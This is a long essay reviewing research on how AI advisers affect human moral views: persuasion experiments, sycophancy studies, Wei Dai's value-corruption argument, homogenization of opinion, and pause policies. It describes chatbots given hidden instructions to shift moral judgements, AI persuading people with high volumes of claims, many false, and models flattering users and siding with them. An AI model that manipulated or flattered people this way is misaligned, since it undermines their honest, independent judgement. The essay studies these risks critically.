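The most direct experiment on moral views used one-sided selection. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating an act, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In half of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act, with hidden instructions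 to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. It encouraged leniency by dwelling on the motives of the person who committed the act and the pressure they were under, and strictness by dwelling on the harm and who suffered it. In the other half, it discussed unrelated topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
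| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Five minutes moved people half a point in one direction and more than a point in the other, and the direction depended on a rule unrelated to the merits of the case.

The immediate shift is fairly well established, but whether it lasts is less certain. Ratings tend to drift towards the middle without any persuasion, since someone who gives the teacher an 8 on a stern day will probably give a little less on an ordinary one. The chatbot always pushed people away from the end of the scale where they had started, so drift would look like persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for this and found that neutral chats left both high and low ratings unchanged straight afterwards. Two weeks later, however,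 the high ratings in the neutral condition had fallen too. The persuaded participants held their new ratings over those two weeks, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign of lasting persuasion, but some of their drop would probably have happened anyway. The overall persuasion score has the same problem, because rises and falls towards the middle add up in the persuaded condition and cancel out in the neutral one.

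Teng and colleagues also infer that participants didn't notice the influence from their rating both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, because people can like an adviser and still notice that it is influencing them. Participants' views on how much punishment the offenders deserved hardly changed, so the conversations may not have affected them very deeply.

In a much larger project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders could win prizes of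 up to £1,000. The debaters among them included four world champions, who had helped choose the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
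| Elite debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shift in opinion is measured relative to people who chatted with an AI about something non-political. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI systems won by volume. The systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more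 likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

This is awkward for the critic, because she wants AI for its speed and command of facts, the same qualities that made it so persuasive. If an AI makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, a member of the assembly has less than half a minute to consider each one. The assembly could require its AI adviser to write at a human pace. That would probably remove most of its persuasive advantage, but it would also slow the advice down. A sensible compromise would be to let the system research at full speed and present the results slowly.

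The effects faded, though. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered from the three policy experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. That fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that adults' changes of opinion seldom last. In the fourth experiment, AI drew more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, but that effect was also gone about four and a half months later.

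So a single conversation has little lasting effect. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which matters more for a ten-year reflection, in which people might consult the same adviser every day. Their participants were also paid to discuss policies with strangers, so the figures may not apply to people's deepest values or to an adviser they have trusted for years.

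### Flattery and one-sided stories

Most AI advisers have no campaign group behind them, so sycophancy is the more likely danger in everyday use. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that every writer was in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. A forum can be mistaken about morality, but a model that sides with the writer in half of these cases is probably responding to who is asking.

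They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI in an eight-round conversation. Some talked to a sycophantic version that affirmed what they had done, and others to a version that didn't. Afterwards, the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the second, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were readier to use it again. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect arose partly because the sycophantic AI said less about the other person and their point of view.

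That last finding matters because understanding other people's views is a large part of moral reflection. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The comparison AI tended to tell users they were wrong, so some of the gap may come from its criticism rather than the other version's flattery.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, using another AI model to classify them so that nobody had to read private chats. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Among other things, the study measured "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when a user hands moral judgements over to the AI. A severe case would be a user who trusts only the AI's ethical guidance.

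Severe cases of this kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000 but more than one in 10,000. If people held 100 million conversations a day with such a system, there would be 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily. Milder problems cluster in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. In a typical case, a user repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulative, and the AI gave a confident verdict on someone it knew only through the user's account, and users seldom pushed back.

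These figures measure risk, and in the main sample Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's values had demonstrably changed for the worse. But their method was very unlikely to detect one, because it relied on users expressing regret in the same conversation, and people whose values shift slowly are unlikely to do that. The researchers did find people who adopted conspiracy theories that the AI confirmed and then acted on them, and most of these users continued to believe the theories.

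Ordinary training may not fix the problem. In a separate set of conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Theirs had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but choosing the answers it scored highest did little to change how common distorting answers were.

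### Corruption that nobody intends

The adviser with the argument about duties was neither flattering nor biased. Wei Dai thinks well-meaning systems like it could corrupt human values on a large scale, as he argued about seven years ago in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page). He also worries that AI's philosophical skill will lag behind its other abilities.

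Dai starts from a known weakness of machine learning systems, which can be reliable on the kind of data they learned from and fail badly on anything else. For example, an image classifier that is nearly always right may misname an object after changes to the picture too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. Dai sees no reason to think that human values are free of this weakness. People formed their moral judgement in a limited range of situations, and outside that range their judgements may be close to random.

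The rule of one person, one vote suits beings who can't be copied. If a digital mind made a million copies of itself the week before an election, someone would have to decide whether each copy gets a vote. She would have no experience to draw on, and she might accept whichever answer her AI adviser explained best.

Dai describes several ways in which a helpful AI could corrupt people's values. It could give people new powers so quickly that their moral thinking can't keep up. It could offer them pleasures that some part of them can't resist, like stronger versions of today's addictive games and social media. And if people ask it to find what they would most want, it has to search a huge number of possibilities for the ones they respond to most strongly. That kind of search is also a good way to find the points where their judgement fails.

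An AI that searches for the most convincing argument can be much more likely to mislead someone than one that picks arguments at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in every thousand moral arguments an AI can think of is a bad one that a particular woman would find irresistible. If it shows her an argument at random, she will almost certainly not see one of these. If it thinks of 1,000 and shows her the one she would find most convincing, there is a 63 per cent chance that the 1,000 include at least one of these bad arguments, in which case the AI will probably show her one. With 5,000 arguments, the chance is over 99 per cent. The AI only has to look for the argument that convinces her most, which is roughly what training on human approval rewards.

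His other worry is AI systems that deliberately manipulate people on behalf of their owners. Dai thinks attackers have an advantage here. An AI can learn to manipulate by trial and error, because it is easy to check whether the target now holds the desired view. A system that protects people has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to score that reliably. People could protect themselves by refusing to listen to anyone, but that would also end their moral development.

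Other researchers raised doubts when Dai discussed the idea with them. They said people can reason step by step and notice when a situation is strange, and that this ability has served them well in environments very unlike those they evolved in. Dai accepts that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but points out that both can go wrong in the same direction. He suggests Nazism and cults as cases in which even human persuaders overcame both. One participant trusts instinct more than reflection, arguing that gut feeling is what makes people object when a grand theory calls for killing a whole class of people. Instinct does protect against monstrous conclusions, but it won't help much in judging the value of a hundred trillion faint lives, about which most people have no settled intuition.

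Dai's argument is an analogy. The experiments above don't test it directly, but they give it some indirect support. Teng and colleagues moved people's judgements about familiar acts, such as a manager promoting a relative, so it would be surprising if judgements about copied voters were steadier. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly larger among people who knew less about an issue (7.0 points against 5.4).

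### Telling moral learning from corruption

Almost any moral change looks like corruption to somebody. The slave traders who worked with John Newton could have said that the abolitionists corrupted him. If people never let an adviser change their values, they would keep every error they have, so the critic can fairly ask how anyone can tell a harmful change from a good one.

Sharma and colleagues say that a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it leaves them with inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically their own, or actions that don't fit their values, meaning the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead him to believe that the forest is only scrubland. Or he might know all the facts and still give in to pressure to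 say that economic needs come first, when that isn't what he cares about. In either case, later regret is a warning sign.

These criteria correctly sort most of the conversations about bacon. The man who learned true facts about pigs has more accurate beliefs and acts on principles he already held. The flattered man has lost his doubts without learning anything, and the campaign group's user has a distorted picture of farming, even though each sentence he heard was true. Newton's change also meets the criteria, since he was already deeply religious when he traded in slaves and only later saw that the trade violated his own principles.

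The criteria work less well for the argument about duties. The man has no false beliefs about pigs, the conclusion feels like his own, and he may never regret it. Someone has to notice that the argument also applies to babies, which brings back the problem of checking philosophical answers. The criteria also give little guidance on changes in someone's deepest principles. If belief in natural slavery was one of Aristotle's deepest principles, an adviser that talked him out of it would have made his judgements less authentic on this account, though most people today would call that moral learning.

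Regret is good evidence that something went wrong, as with the users who sent messages the AI had written for them and soon wished they hadn't. But a lack of regret shows very little, because a person with corrupted values judges the change by those same values. Rather than only waiting for regret, an experimenter could show people the adviser's exact instructions, give them the best argument for the other side, and see whether their new view survived. A view that survived might still be mistaken, but at least it wouldn't depend on what the adviser left out.

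### False beliefs and tests for advisers

The critic has better evidence that AI can correct factual mistakes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with an AI tailored to each person reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which are reputed to resist argument. Hackenburg and colleagues count the study's two-month follow-up among the longest in the field before their own. Luettgau and colleagues, whom Hackenburg and colleagues also cite, found that talking to an AI raised people's political knowledge, though no more effectively than searching the internet. That also counts in the advisers' favour.

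But in 2026 Costello and a larger team reported that language models can also persuade people to *believe* conspiracy theories, so the outcome depends on what the developer or operator tells the system to do. Conspiracy theories are also matters of fact. An AI that talks somebody out of a false belief about vaccines can cite evidence, and anyone can check whether the person now believes something true. We can't check a change of mind about population ethics in the same way. The results support using AI for the factual part of moral reflection, such as telling the assembly what happened to patients in other countries, but they don't show whether to use it for the rest.

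Developers can test advisers before people rely on them, and some of the tests already exist. Cheng and colleagues measured the share of answers in which a model endorses what the user did, and developers could use this measure to check whether a new version flatters people more than the last one. Hackenburg and colleagues used software that picks out each claim in a conversation and checks it by searching the web. They found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification instructions so that others can compare chatbots from different companies.

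Their other remedies are still proposals. They suggest training AI on how people fare in the long run as well as on their immediate approval, and having it stop periodically to ask users how the relationship is going. They describe good behaviour as helping users clarify their own values and offering several perspectives without imposing a judgement. This description could become a test of balance, but someone would have to decide which perspectives to include. If every company used the same list, advice might become fairer, but people's views might also become more alike.

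Warnings seem to be a weak defence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Teng and colleagues cite work by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after researchers warned them about the bias. The users in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering adviser, so a company that fixed its AI's sycophancy could lose customers to one that didn't. A government that wanted AI help with a national reflection could avoid this problem by choosing the adviser itself and publishing its test results, but citizens would then have to trust the government with a very persuasive AI.

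## The risk that AI advice makes moral views alike

If the government chose one AI adviser for the whole national reflection, millions of people would get their advice from the same source, even if that adviser passed every test for accuracy, flattery and manipulation. If it made a mistake about assisted dying, most of the country might make the same mistake, and few people would be in a position to notice. Homogenization is a loss of variety in people's views or in their reasons for holding them, caused here by shared AI advice.

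### Agreement for good reasons

People often agree because the reasons for a view are good. Almost everyone now thinks slavery was wrong, and few people would want more disagreement about it. But if all hundred members of the citizens' assembly came to oppose the assisted dying law, we could not tell from the vote whether they had studied the evidence independently and found the same flaw or had all asked the same chatbot.

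Research on student essays offers a way to tell these cases apart. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compares essays that students wrote alone, essays that AI wrote alone, and essays that students wrote with AI. If the joint essays are close to the AI's, the AI has probably replaced the students' thinking. If they fall about halfway between the two, the students have blended the AI's ideas with their own. An assembly could run the same comparison on moral views to see where its members' agreement came from, though members who moved to the AI's view might have done so because the AI was right.

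Mill's case for hearing opponents, which inspired CONSIDER, applies even to an adviser that is always right, because its conclusions could still become dead dogma if nobody challenged them. In *On Liberty*, Mill expected humanity to settle more and more questions as it improved, and he welcomed this. But he thought people would lose something when the last opponents disappeared, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for them, such as Socratic questioning.

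### What shared advice costs a group

In 1785 Condorcet published an argument for trusting majorities. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make their mistakes independently, a large majority is almost certain to be right. Shared advice makes their mistakes less independent.

Suppose n people each estimate something, such as how many patients a year would choose to die because of pressure from relatives. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that one person's mistake tells us nothing about another's and 1 means that everyone makes the same mistake. If σ² is the variance of one person's error, the variance of the group's average error is

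σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m people with independent errors it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| People | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

However many people join, the effective number never exceeds 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand people are worth about two.

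This can make a group worse at judging even when its members get better. Suppose (with invented figures) that 1,000 people are each typically off by 10 patients. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by about 0.3. Now they all consult the same AI, which cuts each person's typical error to 4 but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5. Their average is now typically off by 2.8, about nine times as much as before.

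But people's errors were never independent. They go to similar schools and read the same newspapers, and Condorcet's contemporaries shared many errors about slavery. If the correlation between people's errors was already 0.2 before anyone consulted the AI, the group's average was typically off by 4.5, so the AI's help improves it after all. So the amount of variety in people's errors before the AI matters as much as the amount it removes. The formula also measures errors from a right answer. A reader who doubts that moral questions have one can instead measure from the view each person would reach after careful thought, but nobody has data on those views.

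Asking several AI systems may do little to avoid the problem, because different systems can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from that of the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The models' majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, hardly more often than the best single model, but would have been right about 94 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent.

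Human judges share mistakes too, but Kohli's effective numbers are higher for them, between 4.0 and 5.8 depending on the data. Adding models hardly helps, because a panel of 32 in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) still provided only about two effective votes on similar tests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21 for ten models on a different task, so even when they agree unanimously, they are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. All of these tests have answers that researchers can mark as right or wrong. The correlation could be higher or lower on moral questions, but somebody who asks nine chatbots about eating pigs and gets similar answers shouldn't count them as nine independent opinions.

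### How alike the models' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that models resemble one another on open-ended questions. The researchers took 100 questions with no single right answer from real chatbot conversations and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They reported 25 of the models in detail. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to score how similar two answers were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same question scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, while answers to unrelated questions scored only 0.1 to 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

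*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that answers to unrelated questions are the wrong baseline, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Answers that addressed the same question but expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

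The river metaphor also dates back to Heraclitus, and people might choose it as often as AI models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this by paying people online to write answers, but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

The evidence on preferences, unlike the evidence on metaphors, includes a comparison with people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied substantially more than the answers of various language models. It also cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people. These studies matter more for moral reflection than the metaphors do, because a narrow range of moral outlooks could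 leave out a consideration that the assembly needs.

### What happens to people who use them

Even if models give similar answers, their users may still think differently. The largest study of AI's effect on public writing, *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), examined 1.5 million petitions on Change.org. In 2023 the site introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The tool reached the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia, so the study compared how petitions changed in those three countries and in Australia. More than half of the petitions published with access to the tool in those weeks seem to have been AI-generated. Access made petitions about 23 per cent more similar to one another, raising the average similarity score by 0.056 from 0.240. It also added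 about 54 words to the typical petition, which had been 110 words long. In titles, words such as "implement" and "establish" became more common, replacing words such as "stop" and "let".

Raters found the new petitions better written and more persuasive, but they attracted no more signatures or comments. The study is good evidence that AI can make a large amount of political writing more alike within weeks. It is weaker evidence that opinions became more alike, because a petition to save a library and a petition to stop a road might score as more similar just because the same tool wrote both.

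Smaller experiments suggest the same. *Technohybridism* (2026) lists several, including one by Padmakumar and He in which writing with a model reduced the variety of content across writers, and one by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from AI made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group more alike. In another, by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. The experiment closest to moral views is by Jakesch and colleagues, whose participants wrote with a model that favoured one side of a debate. This changed both the arguments they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. Most of these studies lasted a single session or used limited samples. Since the persuasive effects of single conversations mostly fade, a narrowing of views might fade too, unless people go back to the same adviser every day.

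### Feedback between models and their users

Daily use could also change the adviser, because companies train new models partly on what people write and prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model this loop mathematically in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. Each person has private evidence about some quantity and reports an overall belief to the AI. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, which each person then treats as new evidence.

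AI advice can double count its users' opinions. Suppose most users, including one woman, are mildly inclined to think that assisted dying laws put pressure on disabled people. The AI learns this from them and tells her that the concern is well founded. She becomes more confident and says so, and the AI learns from that too. After a few rounds everyone is nearly certain, although nobody has learned anything new about how the laws affect disabled people.

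Whether the loop runs away depends on how much the two sides trust each other. Qiu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the group is certain to settle on a false belief if

number of users × AI's trust in users × users' trust in AI > 1

where a trust of 1 means giving the other side's stated confidence full weight. With 100 users, it is enough for each side to give the other slightly more than a tenth of full weight. Below the threshold, the group eventually finds the truth. A country with fifty million users isn't automatically past the threshold, since people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger crowd. The model also leaves out people talking to each other and checking facts, which is most of what an assembly does.

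Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion on a question such as whether population decline is good for young people. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model whose only information was what they had told it. On all four topics, their opinions clustered near one end of the scale.

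Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and ChatGPT models over roughly a year. They measured the variety of ideas in the users' own messages about morality, politics and religion. This variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward after each of three model updates, as one would expect if new models were feeding users' ideas back to them. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest that the rise among GPT-3.5 users may reflect people learning to use the tool for more things.

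Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, study a different danger. Each person in their model has a personal assistant that forms a picture of its user's values, and the assistant's influence pulls the user back towards that picture. Because the picture is partly out of date, the assistant ties its user to the past. Meanwhile the values that suit the society's circumstances keep changing, and people move towards them by learning from experience. In the simplest case, with one person and one assistant,

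lag = (v / w) × (1 + a / m)

Here v is how fast the suitable values change, w is how fast the person learns from experience, a is how strongly the assistant pulls, and m is how fast the assistant updates its picture. By default, Tomašev and colleagues set w to 0.05 and both a and m to 0.1. With these settings, the person trails by 40 steps' worth of change, compared with 20 without the assistant. If the assistant updates four times as fast, the lag falls to 25 steps' worth.

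In simulations of 1,000 people with assistants, Tomašev and colleagues also found that a stronger pull made recovery from a sudden change in circumstances much slower. People kept using their assistants throughout, because each user and their assistant had fallen out of date together and still agreed. The researchers call this a trust trap. Such an assistant might not make people more alike, but it would keep each person closer to their former self, which is also bad for reflection.

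These are simulations, not observations of society. Tomašev and colleagues chose how strongly assistants pull and in which direction, and the lag follows from that choice. They also assume that circumstances push people in the right direction. They admit that this assumption fails if, for example, respect for human rights is being eroded. An assistant that holds people to their older values could then be protective.

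### Belief offloading and loss of skill

The people in these models at least weigh the AI's view against their own. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe people who stop doing so. They distinguish delegation, in which someone asks an AI for research but makes up her own mind, from belief offloading, in which the AI takes over forming or maintaining the belief. In a full case of belief offloading, the person believes something at least partly because of what the AI told her, she then acts on it or reasons from it, and the belief continues to guide her.

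A member of the assembly who asks an AI for the arguments about assisted dying and then weighs them herself has delegated the task of finding them. If she asks it whether the law is just, adopts the answer, argues for it and votes on it a month later, she has offloaded the belief. She may not realise this, because the view could feel like her own throughout. Offloading one belief can also affect others. If she lets the AI tell her which sources are reliable, whatever she later comes to believe from those sources rests partly on its judgement.

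Guingrich and colleagues define belief offloading and give examples, but they offer no data on how common it is. Their conditions also seem to fit much of ordinary life. Someone who takes her view of divorce from a priest believes it because of him, acts on it and keeps it. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI generates and frames ideas instead of passing on a belief that someone else holds, but a good preacher does some of that too. The stronger contrast is scale, since millions of people can offload the same belief onto one system.

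Offloading might also weaken the ability to reflect without help. Medical researchers call this deskilling, which *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines as the loss of a skill through long disuse. It notes that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they wear the skill away. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) points out that a whole profession can lose a skill if nobody remembers how to do the task. *AI as Teammate* regards deskilling as comparatively easy to detect and fix, because doctors do worse on tests they used to pass and the remedy is to practise again. But nobody regularly tests citizens' moral judgement, so a society might lose much of this skill before anyone noticed.

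There is little evidence that AI advice makes moral views alike. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that work on moral deskilling is mostly conceptual. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) cites a survey in which office workers who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically. The survey shows only a correlation between self-reports, and people who already think less critically may be more willing to trust AI.

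Handing technical work to AI may leave people more time for judgement. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that deskilling in technical tasks could become "re-skilling" in human ones. That seems right for an assembly member who lets AI search hospital records and spends the afternoon with a disabled opponent of the law, but not for one who lets AI judge the law for her.

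### Ways to keep variety

The critic can reply that schools, churches and newspapers have always made people alike. Mill complained of this in 1859, writing that people in Britain increasingly read, heard and saw the same things, and that education spread the same influences to everyone. A teenager in a village with one church may meet more moral outlooks in an evening with a chatbot than in years of sermons, so for some people AI adds variety.

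However, churches and newspapers disagreed with one another and took years to change what a population thought. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most people who use language models use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update to one of these can change the advice given to a very large number of people at once. Mill argued that if the state ran schools, they should be one experiment among many competing ones. The same reasoning would count against a single national AI adviser.

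AI can also argue for minority positions when asked. Schaeffer and colleagues changed their request for metaphors, for example by telling models to avoid clichés or to avoid whatever most models would say. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35, although the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. A company could build such instructions into its product so that users wouldn't have to ask. This would take little effort and is probably worth doing. Mill would still have had a reservation, because he thought people should hear a view from somebody who believes it and defends it in earnest. A chatbot that argues for vegetarianism one day and for eating meat the next can supply the arguments, but it won't keep pressing them after the user has lost interest.

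A third possibility is to have several advisers with different values. *AI as IA* (2025) describes a scenario in which people consult various AI advisers, as they now consult various experts, and weigh their advice. Suppose 1,000 people divide evenly among five advisers, and their errors correlate at 0.5 if they share an adviser and are uncorrelated otherwise. The effective number is then about 10, compared with 2 if everyone uses the same adviser. Using a more varied set of advisers need not reduce accuracy. In the study of 32 AI judges, replacing one or two of a panel's most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones raised both the panel's accuracy and its effective number.

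But *AI as IA* also suggests that people might ask a moral adviser to help them do the balancing, which would again give one adviser control. And people who can choose would probably choose advisers that already agree with them. A country with socialist, conservative and Catholic advisers could keep all its variety of views while no group learned anything from the others. By the formula, that would be a success, because it measures how much people's errors differ, not whether people talk to each other. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that personalised AI only shrinks the echo chamber to a single user.

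An assembly could avoid much of this risk by having members write down their own views before consulting any AI, as participants did with the Habermas Machine, to leave a record of what they thought independently. The organisers could assign each member two AI advisers with different values, then have the members argue with one another. Keeping the advice varied in this way takes longer than asking one chatbot, so the assembly would lose some of the speed that the critic values.

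### Model specifications

AI companies publish specifications, sometimes called constitutions, that set out how their models should behave and what they should value. How open an AI adviser is to moral change depends partly on this document. If a company had written one in 1950, it would very likely have described homosexuality as a disorder, and a model that followed it might have repeated that view to users for decades.

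Tomašev and colleagues add such a document to their model as a fixed point that pulls every user towards it. The groups in the simulated society then become less distinct, even when people have little influence on one another. The document's influence is open and well intended, so testing the adviser for hidden persuasion would not reveal it.

Tomašev and colleagues see more promise in documents that rely on judgement than in ones that rely on rules. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says that rules are predictable and easy to check but can lead to poor outcomes in unforeseen situations, while judgement can adapt. Tomašev and colleagues infer that a model trained to use judgement should cope better as moral views change. They also suggest writing a constitution as a family of principles for different contexts, so that the same model could serve communities with different values.

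This would leave room for revision, but it relies more on the model's philosophical competence, which is in doubt. A rule against calling any group of people inferior is crude, but anyone can check whether the model obeys it. If the model uses judgement, someone has to decide whether an unfamiliar moral conclusion is an improvement or a mistake. At present that would mostly be the company, which can rewrite the document at will. A citizens' assembly that relied on the company's model would have no vote on the changes.

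## What a pause would withhold and what it would leave in use

The critic's third premise is that a pause withholds AI help. The treaty in the example stops only the training of stronger models, so the citizens' assembly would keep its forecasting systems, argument maps and deliberation software, faults included. It would lose whatever later models could have done better. Some other kinds of pause would take far more from the assembly.

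### Four kinds of halt

A government that wants to halt AI can cap the training of stronger models, stop companies from releasing them, or limit how people run existing models. It can also choose relinquishment, a permanent decision not to build AI beyond some level.

| Measure | What stays available | What people can still improve | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training stronger models | All existing models and the tools that use them | Instructions, the software around the models, light retraining | Abilities that only stronger models would have |
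| Halt to releasing stronger models | All models already released | The same, and companies can keep improving models for their own use | Public access to the stronger models |
| Limit on running existing models | Whatever the limit exempts, and models people run on their own computers | Tools that use the permitted models | Help they already rely on |
| Permanent relinquishment | Models below the agreed level | Tools that use those models | Stronger help for good, unless a later generation changes its mind |

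A halt to releases is probably the worst kind of pause for moral reflection. Companies would keep developing AI, so the public would face the big decisions just as soon, but would have to prepare for them without the best tools. Meanwhile, the companies' staff could use those tools to argue for the future they prefer. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, suggested something close to this in September 2026. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

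Elmore and De Simone want societies to use a pause to compare building superintelligence with never building it. Relinquishment, a permanent ban from the outset, would settle that choice before societies had compared the two.

### Training caps since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of new technology, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to spend the time making existing systems safer and more accurate, and they didn't ask OpenAI to switch GPT-4 off. In that debate, a pause meant a cap on training. In November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

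A cap at GPT-4's level would have deprived moral reflection of a good deal of help. The best forecasting bots came close to Metaculus's professional forecasters only in 2026, probably because both the models and the programs around them had improved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, makes a similar point about safety research. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

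More recent proposals go further than the 2023 letter. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatures. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely, so it is a pause without a fixed end rather than relinquishment.

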